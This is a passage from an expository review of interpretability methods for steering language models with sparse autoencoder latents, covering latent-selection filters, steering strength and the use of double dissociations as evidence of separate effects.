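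They also filtered latents by an output score, which estimates how a latent affects the model's output, but this helped only modestly. Latents that predicted a topic usually also steered towards it, which seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues. This may be because the two studies measured different outcomes. A latent for baseball can easily make a text mention baseball, but the probability of one correct answer may depend on many things that merely occur alongside the latent.

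*From Input to Output* (2026) isolates the effect of selection by keeping the steering procedure and generated texts the same. It describes both the inputs that activate a latent and the effects of steering with it, and a language model uses these descriptions to select latents for steering. Across 500 pairs of latents and concepts, this selection method raised the steering score, averaged over stricter and looser filters, by 23.2% compared with no filter and by 30.5% compared with the output-score filter. The output-score filter therefore scored about 6% lower than no filter. The unfiltered score was 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 2, so even the improved selection left most latents steering poorly.

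Steering results also depend on how the researcher applies the latent. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that a constant steering strength often made the model repeat single words. When Xie used one selected latent and reduced the strength with each token, SAE steering did better than the mean difference on mathematics benchmarks and equally well on a test of following instructions. A comparison between a latent and a labelled direction is only fair if researchers tune both equally.

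### What a double dissociation would show

The strongest evidence that two directions act separately is a double dissociation, in which each direction changes its own outcome but not the other's. Suppose the model in the running example has a second output that rises by 2 per unit of $a$ and does not depend on $f$.

| Unit step along | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Format latent, $f$ | 3 | 0 |
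| Concept latent, $a$ | 0 | 2 |
| Labelled direction, $u$ | 2.12 | 1.41 |

The two latents show a double dissociation. The labelled direction and the concept latent don't, because the labelled direction changes both outputs.

A double dissociation is much stronger evidence than a small cosine, because it requires both directions to have an effect. Chance alone would produce a small cosine, even between directions that the model ignores. A double dissociation is also stronger evidence than a single dissociation, in which the labelled direction changes an outcome and the latent does not. A single dissociation could happen because the researcher steered too weakly with the latent, but this explanation fails if the latent changes a different outcome at the same strength. General damage to the model can't explain a double dissociation either, because it would probably affect both outcomes.

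In a small experiment, an unintended effect may be substantial even if it is not statistically significant. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand how small such an effect must be to ignore, for example less than a tenth of the intended one, and check that its whole confidence interval is below that limit. She should also repeat the test at several steering strengths, since directions that act separately when steering is weak may interfere when it is strong.

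*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) comes close to a double dissociation. It compares directions that change how a model describes its own attitude to risk with directions that change the risks it takes. Directions for the same outcome were more similar to each other than to directions for the other outcome. Removing the self-report directions left 97% of the effect that a direction based on task instructions had on behaviour, and 92% for one based on the model's own choices. Conversely, removing the behavioural directions left 102% of the effect of task instructions on self-report.

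The paper then removed twelve directions for simple shortcuts. The direction based on the model's own choices kept 74% of its effect on behaviour, but the one based on task instructions kept only 32%, because it relied largely on cues about quantities. The instruction-based direction acted separately from the self-report directions, but mostly through this confound.
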